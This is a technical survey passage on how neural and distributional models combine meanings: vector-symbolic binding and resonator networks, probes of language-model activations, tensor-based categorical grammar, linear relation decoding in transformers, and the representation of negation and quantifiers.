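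Removing directions also destroys information, so nobody can unbind a filler directly, and every query requires a codebook search. Pence and colleagues reply that noisy unbinding requires one anyway. The noise formula assumes that the fillers are independent, so it doesn't cover one filler in two roles. If two random contexts each remove r of the d directions, the definitions imply that one filler bound to both has a similarity of about (1 − r/d)ᵖ. For r = 2, d = 200 and p = 2 this is 0.98, so the memory would barely distinguish the user as deceiver from the user as deceived. A context has to remove most of the directions to separate the two roles clearly.

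### Factoring a product

Unbinding is simple when the role is known but much harder when every factor is unknown. Suppose a vector s is the product of a relation, an agent and a patient, each from its own codebook of 100 vectors. There are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible combinations, and a fourth factor would make it 100 million. Comparing s with each codebook separately doesn't help, because a product of random vectors is nearly perpendicular to all of its factors.

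The resonator network, which Frady and others introduced in 2020, searches all the combinations at once. It exploits the fact that if two of the factors are known, multiplying s by them leaves the third. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a guess for each factor that is the sum of every vector in its codebook, rounded to +1s and −1s.
2. Multiply s by the current guesses for the agent and the patient. The result is a noisy estimate of the relation.
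3. Take the inner product of this estimate with every relation in the codebook. Add up the relations, using the inner products as weights, and round the result to get the new guess.
4. Update the agent and the patient in the same way, and repeat until the guesses stop changing.

In symbols, with the codebook's vectors as the columns of X, step 3 is

x̂ ← sign(X Xᵀ (s ⊙ ŷ ⊙ ẑ))

Giving the right relation slightly more weight than the others improves the estimates of the agent and patient, which in turn increases that weight. Each round takes 300 comparisons instead of a million.

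The search can fail because the starting guesses are only weakly similar to the right vectors. For a codebook of D vectors, the starting guess has a cosine of about √(2/(πD)) with the right vector. Multiplying by two such guesses gives the right relation an expected score of 2d/(πD), with noise of standard deviation √d. With d = 1,000 and D = 20, both are about 32, so the right relation starts with an advantage of one standard deviation. With D = 100, the advantage is a fifth as large. Later rounds may amplify it, but this isn't guaranteed, and the guesses can settle on a wrong combination or cycle.

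The answer is easy to check when s is a single noise-free product, because multiplying the right factors together reproduces s exactly. If s is a sum of several facts, the other facts act as noise from the start, and even the right factors match s only partly.

### Random codewords and learned features

All of these results assume that someone drew the vectors at random and kept a list of them. A language model learns its features from text, where many of them occur together, and no list of them exists.

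The basic equation for crosstalk carries over. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) split the reading of a feature into the feature's own signal, crosstalk from other features, and a residual for anything the model of features leaves out. The crosstalk adds up differently, however. In a random codebook, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. With d = 1,000 and 100 active vectors, the typical crosstalk is about 0.3 times the signal. If overlaps of the same typical size, 1/√d, all had the same sign, they would add up to about 3 times the signal.

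Such a coincidence is very unlikely in a random codebook with random contents, but it might be common in a language model. If the feature for deception overlaps slightly with those for secrecy, persuasion and planning, and the four tend to occur in the same texts, their crosstalk will push the reading in the same direction every time. Training can also make overlaps harmless. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks in which features that rarely occur together point in opposite directions, and others in which related features overlap in ways that help reconstruct each other. A learned code may therefore be better or worse than a random one, and we can't tell which from the capacity formulas.

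The difference between typical and worst cases also explains an apparent conflict between the two theories. Under Frady and colleagues' rule, the dimension d must grow in proportion to k, the number of stored items. According to the results that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear readout needs a dimension that grows almost as k². The second requirement is stricter because the error must be small for every possible combination of k features, including those whose overlaps all line up. With overlaps of 1/√d, the worst-case crosstalk is k/√d, and keeping it small requires d to grow as k².

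Nonlinear readouts can do better. If only a few features are active, and their directions are known and meet certain conditions, an optimisation procedure for finding the sparsest explanation can recover the features exactly with a dimension roughly proportional to k. A simpler example from the survey stores two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, a readout that separates positive from negative values recovers 99% of the variance of each feature. No linear readout recovers more than half, so linear probes do badly here, as they do on the onion representation.

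The missing codebook may be the bigger obstacle. Matching a noisy vector against a codebook gives a definite answer, but if the right concept isn't in the codebook, the closest match will be wrong. The resonator network needs a separate codebook for every factor. Researchers can try to learn a dictionary from activations, as a later section describes, but success at recovering values when the directions are known doesn't imply success at finding the directions, or vice versa.

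Direct evidence that networks use these binding operations is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study of CLIP with largely negative results, but also signs that language models compute the XOR of two features (whether exactly one is present). Kanerva also used XOR, but on entire dense vectors rather than a pair of sparse features.

### The Hyperdimensional Probe

One way around the missing codebook is to supply one. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained networks to translate language-model activations into vector-symbolic form. Their prompts were analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". They took the last token's activations from the upper half of the model's layers, grouped similar layers into five clusters, and added the cluster averages to get one vector. A network with 55 to 71 million parameters then learned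 to turn that vector into

sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso)

The codebook had 2,996 random vectors, each with 4,096 entries. For a new prompt, the researchers could multiply the network's output by the vector for "Mexico" and look for the closest match in the codebook, hoping to find "peso".

They tested the probe on six models, from GPT-2 with 355 million parameters to Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion. On average it found the missing word in 83% of prompts and found nothing in 12%. For arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found nothing about 90% of the time. The best-known alternative, which applies the model's output layer directly to the activations, produced no relevant concept in almost 30% of prompts. Sparse autoencoders had the missing word among their ten strongest features 46% of the time.

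These scores show that the activations contain information about the analogy, since a probe trained on shuffled activations learned almost nothing. But they don't show that the language model multiplies vectors in this way. Bronzini and colleagues chose the formula as a training target, and a large enough network could learn to produce the vectors it defines from activations with a completely different structure.

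The probe may also have supplied some of the answers. The test prompts used a new wording ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to") but the same word pairs as the training prompts, so a probe that detects "Mexico" and "currency" could have learned to add "peso". That could explain why the probe usually found the answer even though Llama 4 Scout's most likely next word was correct in only 8% of prompts. Bronzini and colleagues suggest instead that the model had encoded the word but didn't output it, and they note that it often predicted a space first. Testing the probe on word pairs left out of its training would help separate these explanations. The researchers also chose the vector to unbind with partly by checking which result matched the prompt's words or the correct answer, which may have raised the score.

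A more basic limitation of the chosen target is that it can't represent who deceives whom. Multiplication ignores order, so model ⊙ user is the same as user ⊙ model, and the product shows that the two words belong together but not which has which role. Adding role vectors or permutations would fix this, and the capacity formulas suggest that 4,096 entries would be ample for a few pairs. The main experiments were also purely observational and included no edits like those of McCoy and colleagues.

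### Attention as unbinding

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that transformers already contain an approximate vector-symbolic architecture. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each token's activation into a query, a key and a value. Token i compares its query qᵢ with every key kⱼ and receives a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩/√n)

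and n is the number of entries in a key. In Dhayalkar's reading, keys are roles, values are fillers, and a query is the role that a token wants to look up. The attention weights carry out the unbinding, and the residual stream adds up the results. The match should be best when the keys are nearly perpendicular and each query picks out only a few of them. Dhayalkar attributes some reasoning errors, such as confusing two variables, to keys that overlap too much.

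The paper is a conceptual synthesis, and its case rests on the similarity between the formulas. Part of that similarity is exact. Without the exponential, the output would be

Σⱼ vⱼ ⟨kⱼ, qᵢ⟩ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) qᵢ

which is a sum of Smolensky's tensor products, unbound with the query. So this simplified form of attention matches the full tensor product more closely than it matches the compressed products of Plate, Kanerva and Gayler.

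The exponential can greatly reduce crosstalk. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens whose keys are random vectors of length 1 with 64 entries, and the query equals one of the keys. In the simplified version, the other 999 values add noise about four times as long as the right value. If the learned matrices scale the scores so that the matching key gets 10 and the others get random scores with a standard deviation of 1.25, the exponential gives the right value about 91% of the weight. Ordinary attention can do this because it keeps every key and value separate until the lookup. The limits on what fits into one sum apply only afterwards, when the outputs of many attention heads and layers accumulate in one residual stream.

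Dhayalkar accepts that real attention heads often have overlapping keys, spread their weight widely and serve several purposes, and proposes measuring how "VSA-like" each one is. According to the crosstalk theory, if errors in tracking variables come from overlapping keys, they should become more frequent as the relevant keys become more similar, and moving those keys apart inside the network should reduce them. Until someone tests this, the strongest evidence for role-filler structure in language models comes from the substitution and editing experiments of the previous section, which don't depend on interpreting attention as binding.

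## Words as functions: matrices, tensors and grammar

In all the methods so far, each word contributes a vector, and something else marks its position or role. Formal semantics instead treats some words as functions that act on others, as Frege did with "conquered". Montague treated adjectives as functions that take the meaning of a noun and return the meaning of a longer phrase. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, explain why this works better than treating "red car" as the overlap between red things and cars. A fake gun isn't a gun, and a red watermelon is red on the inside while a red Ferrari is red on the outside. But formal semantics doesn't specify how to construct such functions. If noun meanings are vectors, the simplest functions on them are matrices, and researchers can estimate the matrix entries from a large body of text.

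### An adjective as a matrix

Baroni and Zamparelli compute a phrase as

red car = RED × car

where "car" is a vector with 300 entries and RED is a 300 × 300 matrix. In terms of Mitchell and Lapata's general additive formula, p = Au + Bv, they drop the adjective's own vector and give each adjective its own B.

To find the matrix, they treated every adjective–noun phrase as if it were a single word and counted its contexts. This gave them pairs of vectors, such as "car" and "red car", and they looked for the matrix that came closest to turning the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. *Linguistic Matrix Theory* (2017), a later study that learned matrices for verbs as well as adjectives, gives the standard least-squares solution:

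M = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is a noun vector, and the same row of Y is the vector for the phrase with that noun. (M multiplies row vectors from the right.)

A few nouns aren't enough to determine an adjective's matrix. *Pregroup Grammars, their Syntax and Semantics* (2021) has a three-dimensional example in which "red" changes the vector for "lumberjack" from (0, 91, 6) to (0, 16, 73). One matrix that does this divides the second entry by 5.7 and multiplies the third by 12.2, but infinitely many others would fit. In 300 dimensions, determining the matrix takes at least 300 nouns for each adjective. Baroni and Zamparelli had only about 200 nouns for some adjectives, so they used a form of regression that first condenses each noun vector to 50 numbers.

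They tested 36 common adjectives in 26,440 phrases. For each phrase, they learned the matrix from the adjective's other phrases, predicted the missing vector, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by similarity to the prediction. The table shows where the phrase's real vector came in this ranking:

| Method | Rank at the 25th percentile | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix for each adjective | 17 | 170 |
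| Addition | 27 | 257 |
| Noun alone | 72 | 448 |
| Multiplication | 279 | 1,000 or more |
| The same two matrices for all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or more |

The matrices clearly beat addition, but they were far from accurate. For 27% of phrases, the real vector wasn't among the 1,000 closest to the predicted one. Some of these failures may come from bad targets, since the real vector for a rare phrase is based on few examples. For example, the real vector for "young photo" was closest to "important song", while the predicted one was closest to "young image". The method did best with very frequent adjectives that have many senses, and reached a median rank of 34 for "new".

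The last row of the table is Emiliano Guevara's version of Au + Bv, with one matrix for the adjective position and one for the noun position. Its poor result suggests that a fixed transformation for each position can't capture how differently adjectives behave. However, it was trained on only 2,000 phrases, drawn from just 36 adjectives. In Guevara's own experiment, which used a wider variety of adjectives, it beat both addition and multiplication on a similar ranking task.

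Adjective matrices can also be applied in sequence. "Large black dog" is LARGE × (BLACK × dog), and the order usually matters because matrix multiplication does not commute. But "red car" and "the car is red" need separate matrices for "red", and nothing in the method makes the two matrices similar. Baroni and Zamparelli acknowledge that their model is too sensitive to syntax in this respect.

Dinu and Baroni (2014), in *How to make words with vectors*, learned to map a phrase vector back to its words. For an adjective–noun phrase, one matrix turns the phrase vector into two vectors, and the closest matches in a list of known words give the adjective and the noun. They used this to generate paraphrases and to translate phrases between English and Italian. The method resembles unbinding followed by a codebook search, although this comparison is an inference. A linear map from 300 numbers to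 600 can't recover every possible pair of vectors, so the method depends on the list of words to correct its errors. It also requires specifying in advance that the vector stands for an adjective and a noun.

### A parse as a series of multiplications

Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark's categorical model, also from 2010, extends the idea to every kind of word. For adjectives the two approaches coincide, as *Concrete Sentence Spaces for Compositional Distributional Models of Meaning* (2011) points out. The categorical model takes its grammar from the mathematician Joachim Lambek. A pregroup grammar, as he called it, gives every word a type made from a few basic ones, here n for nouns and s for sentences. The type nʳ means that the word needs a noun on its left, and nˡ means that it needs one on its right. A noun cancels with a matching nʳ or nˡ next to it. An adjective has the type n nˡ, because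 it takes a noun on its right and gives back a noun. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ. For "dogs chase cats" the types are

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s

Both nouns cancel and s remains, so the words form a grammatical sentence.

Coecke and colleagues noticed that these cancellations have the same mathematical structure as operations on vectors. Nouns get vectors in one space and sentences get vectors in another. A word with a longer type gets a tensor, which is a table with one index for each basic type, so a transitive verb has three indices. Each cancellation becomes a contraction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

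sentenceₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ dogsᵢ · chaseᵢₖⱼ · catsⱼ

For a small example with invented numbers, let nouns have one entry for fierceness and one for timidity, with dogs = (3, 1) and cats = (1, 2). Sentences also have two entries, for "plausible" and "implausible". The tensor for "chase" then has eight entries:

| Subject | Object | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| fierce | fierce | 1 | 1 |
| fierce | timid | 2 | 0 |
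| timid | fierce | 0 | 2 |
| timid | timid | 1 | 1 |

Contracting with "cats" removes the object index. For a fierce subject, the plausible entry becomes 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and the implausible one 1·1 + 0·2 = 1. For a timid subject, the two entries are 2 and 4. These four numbers form the matrix for "chase cats". Contracting this matrix with "dogs" gives the result for "dogs chase cats", which is 3·5 + 1·2 = 17 for plausible and 3·1 + 1·4 = 7 for implausible. "Cats chase dogs" gives (7, 17), so the result depends on who chases whom.

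The model represents a noun's role without role vectors, because the role depends on which index of the verb tensor the noun contracts with. Coecke and colleagues see two advantages over tensor products of words and roles. The model doesn't require working out a vector for each role, and it puts sentences of any structure in one space. If every tensor entry is restricted to 0 or 1, the model becomes a version of Montague's true-or-false semantics.

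Unbinding can recover the parts of a sentence from Smolensky's tensor products, but it doesn't work in the categorical model's shared sentence space. The categorical model computes the vector (17, 7) from the words in the sentence, and many other nouns and verbs would give the same two numbers, so "dogs" and "cats" can't be recovered from it.

### The cost of a verb

The size of a tensor multiplies with every index. If nouns and sentences both have 300 dimensions, the numbers are as follows:

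| Word | Type | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | n | 300 |
| Adjective | n nˡ | 90,000 |
| Transitive verb | nʳ s nˡ | 27 million |
| Ditransitive verb, such as "give" | nʳ s nˡ nˡ | 8.1 billion |

A thousand transitive verbs would take 27 billion numbers, as many as a medium-sized language model has. Learning these numbers is even harder than storing them. Regression for a transitive verb has to estimate 90,000 weights for each entry of the sentence vector, one for every combination of a subject entry and an object entry. Few verbs occur with anywhere near 90,000 different pairs of nouns. The regression would also need real sentence vectors as targets, and counting contexts can't produce them.

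Researchers therefore looked for cheaper verbs. *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations* (2011) gives the sentence space one dimension for every pair of noun dimensions. It then sets each entry of the verb's tensor to zero unless the sentence index matches the subject and object indices. This leaves a 300 × 300 matrix C, and the sentence has the entries subjectᵢ · Cᵢⱼ · objectⱼ. A simple way to fill in C is to add up the outer products of the subjects and objects that occur with the verb:

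C = Σ subject ⊗ object

This requires no regression. However, a transitive sentence now has 90,000 entries and an intransitive one built the same way has 300, so the two are no longer comparable. With this shortcut, the model loses its shared sentence space, which was one of its main attractions.

*A Compositional Explanation of the Pet Fish Phenomenon* (2015) goes further and reduces the adjective "pet" to a vector, the sum of the vectors for nouns that occur with it, such as "dog", "cat" and "spider". Multiplying this vector entry by entry with the vector for "fish" is enough to make "pet fish" more similar to "goldfish" than "fish" alone is. But this is the same multiplication Mitchell and Lapata used, with a better vector for the adjective.

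### Small benchmarks

*Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh, 2011) reported the model's first test on real data, using word matrices learned from the British National Corpus. The model matched its competitors on Mitchell and Lapata's 2008 sentences, which had only a subject and a verb, and beat them on new sentences with objects. *Experimenting with Transitive Verbs in a DisCoCat* (2011), by the same researchers, used the new sentences to compare three ways of constructing the verb matrices.

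*Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) explains the task with the ambiguous verb "file". In a good model, "woman files application" should be closer to "woman registers application" than to "woman smooths application". Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh took the better results on longer sentences as a sign of the model's compositional power. But as in Mitchell and Lapata's phrase test, the grammatical roles are the same on both sides of each comparison, so a model could do well without representing them. The results could also have improved because a second noun helps select the verb's sense.

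The fixed sentence pattern also avoided most of the difficulty of parsing. To process ordinary text, the model would need a reliable parser to give every word a type, and a separate tensor for each type a word can have. An adverb that modifies verb phrases, for example, would have to turn one 90,000-entry matrix into another, which again takes 8.1 billion numbers. None of these experiments was on that scale.

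### From sentences to text circuits

Coecke himself lists three flaws in the model in *The Mathematics of Text Structure* (2019). The model does not explain how sentences combine into a text. It gives words fixed meanings, although a reader's understanding of a character changes as a story goes on. It also does not specify the sentence space, which is why plausibility could be chosen without justification in the example above.

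The obvious way to combine sentences is to join them all with "and", but this ignores their order, so Coecke calls the result a bag of sentences. Order doesn't matter for unrelated news items, but it does for a mayonnaise recipe, where the steps have to be done in sequence.

His alternative is the text circuit. Each noun the text is about, such as a character, becomes a wire that carries its current state. A sentence is a box that takes in these states and returns updated ones. In "Alice is a dog. Bob is a person. Alice bites Bob", the first two sentences update Alice and Bob, so the third describes a dog biting a person. This avoids the problem of the sentence space, because a sentence is now a process that changes nouns and doesn't need a space of its own.

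The circuit resembles a transformer in that both update a running state, though that is this report's inference, not Coecke's. But a character in the circuit has one wire throughout the text, whereas a transformer starts a new residual stream each time the character's name appears.

Text circuits can still require very large matrices. Two nouns with 300 dimensions each have a joint space of 90,000 dimensions, so an unrestricted matrix that updates both has 8.1 billion entries. Coecke suggests that many verbs could apply one adjective to the subject and another to the object. "Paints", for example, puts a brush in the subject's hand and changes the object's colour. This takes only two 300 × 300 matrices, but as he acknowledges, it fails for "is married to", which links two particular people. It would also fail for "deceives" because, as with tensor products, separate deceiver and deceived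 roles don't record who deceived whom when there are two deceptions.

Coecke argues for continuing by analogy with astronomy. Ptolemy's model of the planets made good predictions for centuries because astronomers could always add another epicycle. Copernicus and Kepler understood the planets better, but their approach took much longer to produce better predictions. Coecke thinks that neural networks, which can approximate almost any function, are like Ptolemy's model. He expects that understanding the structural core of language will eventually lead to better predictions too.

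So far, the evidence has gone against this expectation. In 2019 Coecke could cite proof-of-concept experiments on a few academic benchmarks. Transformers have since become good at language without being given a parse or a tensor for each grammatical type. The argument that good predictions don't amount to understanding has held up better, since researchers still struggle to explain how these networks combine meanings.

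### Relations as matrices in language models

A language model has no separate matrix for each verb, but part of its computation can sometimes be summarised by one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models complete sentences such as "Miles Davis plays the …". Let s be a middle-layer activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", and o the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps separate the two. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single formula could replace them for every musician:

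o ≈ βWs + b

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, trace the idea of a relation as a matrix to work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton in 2001, and liken it to the matrices of Coecke and colleagues. Some algebra supports the comparison. Contracting the cheap verb matrix C with a subject alone gives

Σ ⟨subject, subjectₗ⟩ · objectₗ

where l runs over the examples used to build C. For "plays", this is a mixture of instruments, weighted by how similar each one's player is to Miles Davis.

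Hernandez and colleagues found W differently from Baroni and Zamparelli. For each of eight examples, they calculated how a small change in each entry of s would change each entry of o, which gives a matrix of derivatives. W is the average of these eight matrices. They calculated b from the same examples. The factor β, which is greater than 1, corrects for W's tendency to underestimate changes. Ordinary regression on eight examples gave worse predictions.

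"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a linear formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used only facts that the model knew. For almost half of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. For others it failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers.

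The formula also worked in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues took o′ from a guitarist and added an approximate version of W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s. These edits usually succeeded for the same relations that had accurate formulas, which is evidence that the model uses the information W extracts.

One application, called the attribute lens, applies the formula for one relation to any activation. In a test on prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the capital again, GPT-J gave the right answer only 2% of the time. The lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time. So the activations often still held the correct fact when the output was false.

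A failure of the formula doesn't prove that the information is missing or nonlinear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's answers to questions about a sentence, such as its tense, from an activation computed without the question. For tense and truthfulness, the probes' predictions closely matched the answers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The derivative method came close only for truthfulness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes were trained on thousands of sentences and the two methods used different prompts. The probes also had at most 20 possible answers to choose from, so their success doesn't show that a linear map could identify a chief executive.

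### Specific relations or coarse categories

A linear map that works well for "capital of" may not be specific to capitals. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic all scored around 65% on one another's subjects, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Relations whose answers were countries formed a similar group. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

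This would help explain why the maps compress so well. Storing all 47 for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a small set of shared tensors to produce them. Contracting these tensors with a vector for a relation gives the relation's matrix, much as contracting "chase" with "cats" gave the matrix for "chase cats". Fewer than a million numbers were enough to outperform separately trained maps. But some of that success was memorisation. On new subjects from a larger set of relations, the shared tensors were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. For new relations, they worked only when training had included a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on operations such as "plus 6", they were right 96% of the time on operations left out of training.

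Swapping maps between occupations and degrees doesn't fully settle the question, because each of these subjects has only one gender-related answer in the data. A harder test uses two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They split each formula into a part that depends on the country, βWs, and a constant, b. The capital formula gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, and still did so for 12 when its βWs was replaced with the one from the largest-city formula. The constant alone gave no correct capitals. Putting the capital formula's βWs into the largest-city formula reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. For 24 athletes, swapping the parts between "plays the sport"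 and "plays the position" made almost no difference.

So in these cases the matrix mostly brings out what the network associates with the subject, and the constant selects the relation. A constant can do this because each candidate answer's score is roughly the sum of a score from each part. Suppose the part for Turkey gives Istanbul 6, Ankara 5 and Paris 0, while the constant for capitals gives them 1, 3 and 3. The totals are 7, 8 and 3, so the answer is Ankara, although neither part alone singles it out. This is close to the additive models of phrase meaning, because combining "Turkey" with "capital" is enough to find the answer without recording how the two are related.

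Rohweder and colleagues also found that they could predict which relations would have good formulas without using the relations themselves. They built a readout from the prompt "… is known for" and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. This ranking correlated with the formula's accuracy at 0.74 across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, and at between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. The formula matched the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals, which the countries readily evoke, but 7.5% of the time for people's fathers, whom most people's names don't evoke.

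They also warn that some good scores mean little. The usual test checks only the first token of an answer, and when asked where a person studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A formula that always returned "University" would match the model in those 54 cases without identifying any particular university.

Word forms seem to work differently. Xia and Kalita removed the constant and used Ws alone. For 14 relations such as singular to plural, this still matched GPT-J 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full formula. For other relations, the match rate fell from 61% to 40%. Without the constant, W has to contain the information that the task is to form a plural. Matrices for word forms may therefore be specific to a relation, unlike those for capitals and sports, but nobody has yet tried the recombination test on word forms.

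A formula for "deceives" would face another problem. The activation at "Miles Davis" can include the trumpet because the network learned that fact in training. But in "the model plans to deceive the user", the target comes after the deceiver, and the language models in these studies process text from left to right. The activation at "model" can't contain anything about later words, so a map applied there couldn't find the user. A map applied at "user" or a later token might find the deceiver, but the experiments above covered stored facts, word forms, arithmetic and properties of whole sentences, not relations newly introduced by the text.

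## Negation, quantifiers and other words that act as operators

"Red" adds a property to the description of a car, but "not", "every" and "fake" change how the rest of the description applies. Such words are operators, or functions in Montague's sense, and they are hard to represent by adding another vector to a sum.

### Why "not" is not an addition

Let the vector (1, 0) stand for true and (0, 1) for false. In the categorical model, Coecke and colleagues represented "not" by the matrix that swaps the two entries:

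NOT × (1, 0) = (0, 1) and NOT × (0, 1) = (1, 0)

No single vector can negate both truth values by addition. If true is (1, 0) and false is (0, 1), adding (−1, 1) turns true into false, but it turns false into (−1, 2), which is neither truth value. Turning false into true requires adding (1, −1). Other encodings have the same problem, because adding a vector moves every input in the same direction, while negation has to move true and false in opposite directions.

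This also limits what a linear probe can read. Suppose an activation has one feature, m, for whether a city and a country belong together, and another, p, for whether the sentence lacks the word "not":

| Sentence | m | p | Truth (m · p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | +1 |

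No score of the form am + bp + c is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. The scores of the two true sentences add up to 2c, and so do those of the two false sentences, so c would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore read the truth of all four sentences only if the network has already combined the two features nonlinearly.

Negating a whole sentence can be treated as swapping its truth value, but "blue" has no truth value, and something that is not blue usually still has a colour. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, therefore divide a word's vector into a domain part, which "blue" and "red" share, and a value part, in which they differ. "Not" leaves the domain unchanged and multiplies the value by a number between −1 and 0. If that number is −0.5 and "bad" has the value −1, "not bad" has the value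 0.5, which is weaker praise than "good", whose value is 1. "Not not bad" has the value −0.25, which is less negative than "bad".

They then show that a simplified form of an existing network cannot represent this. In the network, which Socher and colleagues introduced in 2012, every word has a vector v for its content and a matrix M for its effect on other words. Without the nonlinear steps, words a and b combine as follows:

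- vector of the phrase: Mₐv_b + M_bvₐ
- matrix of the phrase: Mₐ + M_b

For the first formula to work with every word, "not" needs a matrix that inverts the value part and a vector of zeros, so that it acts purely as a function with no content of its own. But the second formula passes the matrix for "not" on to the phrase, where it keeps affecting words it shouldn't. "This car is not blue" would describe something that is not blue and also not quite a car. Hermann and colleagues solve this by giving each word a number that controls how much of its matrix carries over, and that number is zero for "not". They proposed this on theoretical grounds and left experiments for later.

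Other proposals treat negation as subtraction. For search engines, Widdows and Peters (2003) defined "A NOT B" as the vector for A minus its component along B. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) represents nouns as matrices and a negated noun as the identity matrix minus the noun's matrix. In both cases the subtracted term depends on the other words, so "not" still has no fixed vector to add.

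### Red cars, skilful surgeons and fake guns

Semanticists classify adjectives by what follows from a phrase that contains them:

| Class | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | It is a car, and it is red |
| Subsective | skilful surgeon | She is a surgeon, but may not be skilful at other things |
| Privative | fake gun | It is not a gun |

Adding features works well for intersective adjectives such as "red". A readout of red + car finds both features, and a red car is both red and a car. In *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, Grefenstette compared models on sentences with two adjectives. Adding each adjective to its noun and multiplying the results by the verb gave a correlation of 0.24 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 for multiplying everything. He suggested that addition helped because intersective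 adjectives add information to the noun, but the difference is small, and his best model, which didn't add adjectives, reached 0.27.

With a subsective adjective, the sum loses information. If a surgeon also plays the violin, skilful + surgeon + violinist doesn't show whether she is skilful at surgery or at the violin. This is the binding problem again, and binding "skilful" to "surgeon" would solve it.

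Binding alone doesn't handle privative adjectives such as "fake", because fake + gun still contains the full gun vector. "Fake" could subtract the noun's vector, but it would then have to subtract a different vector for each noun, such as "gun" or "passport". It also has to keep part of the noun's meaning, since a fake gun looks like a gun. A matrix could keep the noun's appearance features and reverse its function features, much as Hermann and colleagues' "not" keeps a word's domain and inverts its value.

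No published work seems to have tested whether language models represent the three classes differently in their activations. A simple test would be to train a probe for guns on ordinary text and apply it, layer by layer, to the last token of "fake gun".

### The nonlinear step in "every"

*Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) shows that tensors can reproduce all of predicate logic except the quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". Each individual gets a separate dimension, for example John = (1, 0, 0), Chris = (0, 1, 0) and Tom = (0, 0, 1). If John and Chris are mathematicians and Tom isn't, the matrix for "is a mathematician" has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by Tom's vector gives (0, 1), which represents false. Relations such as "loves" need a tensor with three indices, and "and", "or" and "if" each need one with eight entries.

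Quantifiers such as "some" and "every" depend on which individuals have a property, and a single truth value doesn't record that. Grefenstette therefore represents a set as a vector with one entry per individual, 1 for members and 0 for the rest. If the individuals are two dogs and a cat, in that order, and the second dog and the cat are brown, the dogs are (1, 1, 0) and the brown things are (0, 1, 1). Taking the smaller number at each position gives (0, 1, 0), the brown dogs. "Some dog is brown" is true if this vector isn't zero, and "Every dog is brown" is true if it equals the vector for the dogs.

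Neither test is linear. A linear function always maps the zero vector to itself, but when the set of brown dogs is empty, "some dog is brown" should return (0, 1). If one of two dogs is brown, multiplication and addition can still count the brown dogs and all the dogs, but they can't compare the two counts and return true or false.

*A Generalised Quantifier Theory of Natural Language in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Hedges and Sadrzadeh, 2016) makes quantifiers linear by giving every set its own dimension. It builds on a 1981 theory in which "every dog" denotes the collection of all sets that contain every dog. Suppose there are three animals, dogs a and b and cat c. "Every dog" then denotes the sets {a, b} and {a, b, c}, while "some dog" denotes the six sets that contain at least one dog. If b is the only brown dog, "some dog is brown" is true because {b} is one of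 those six sets, and "every dog is brown" is false because {b} is neither {a, b} nor {a, b, c}. In vector form, "every" is a matrix that turns the vector for {a, b} into the sum of the vectors for {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The inner product of this sum with the vector for {b} is 0, which means false.

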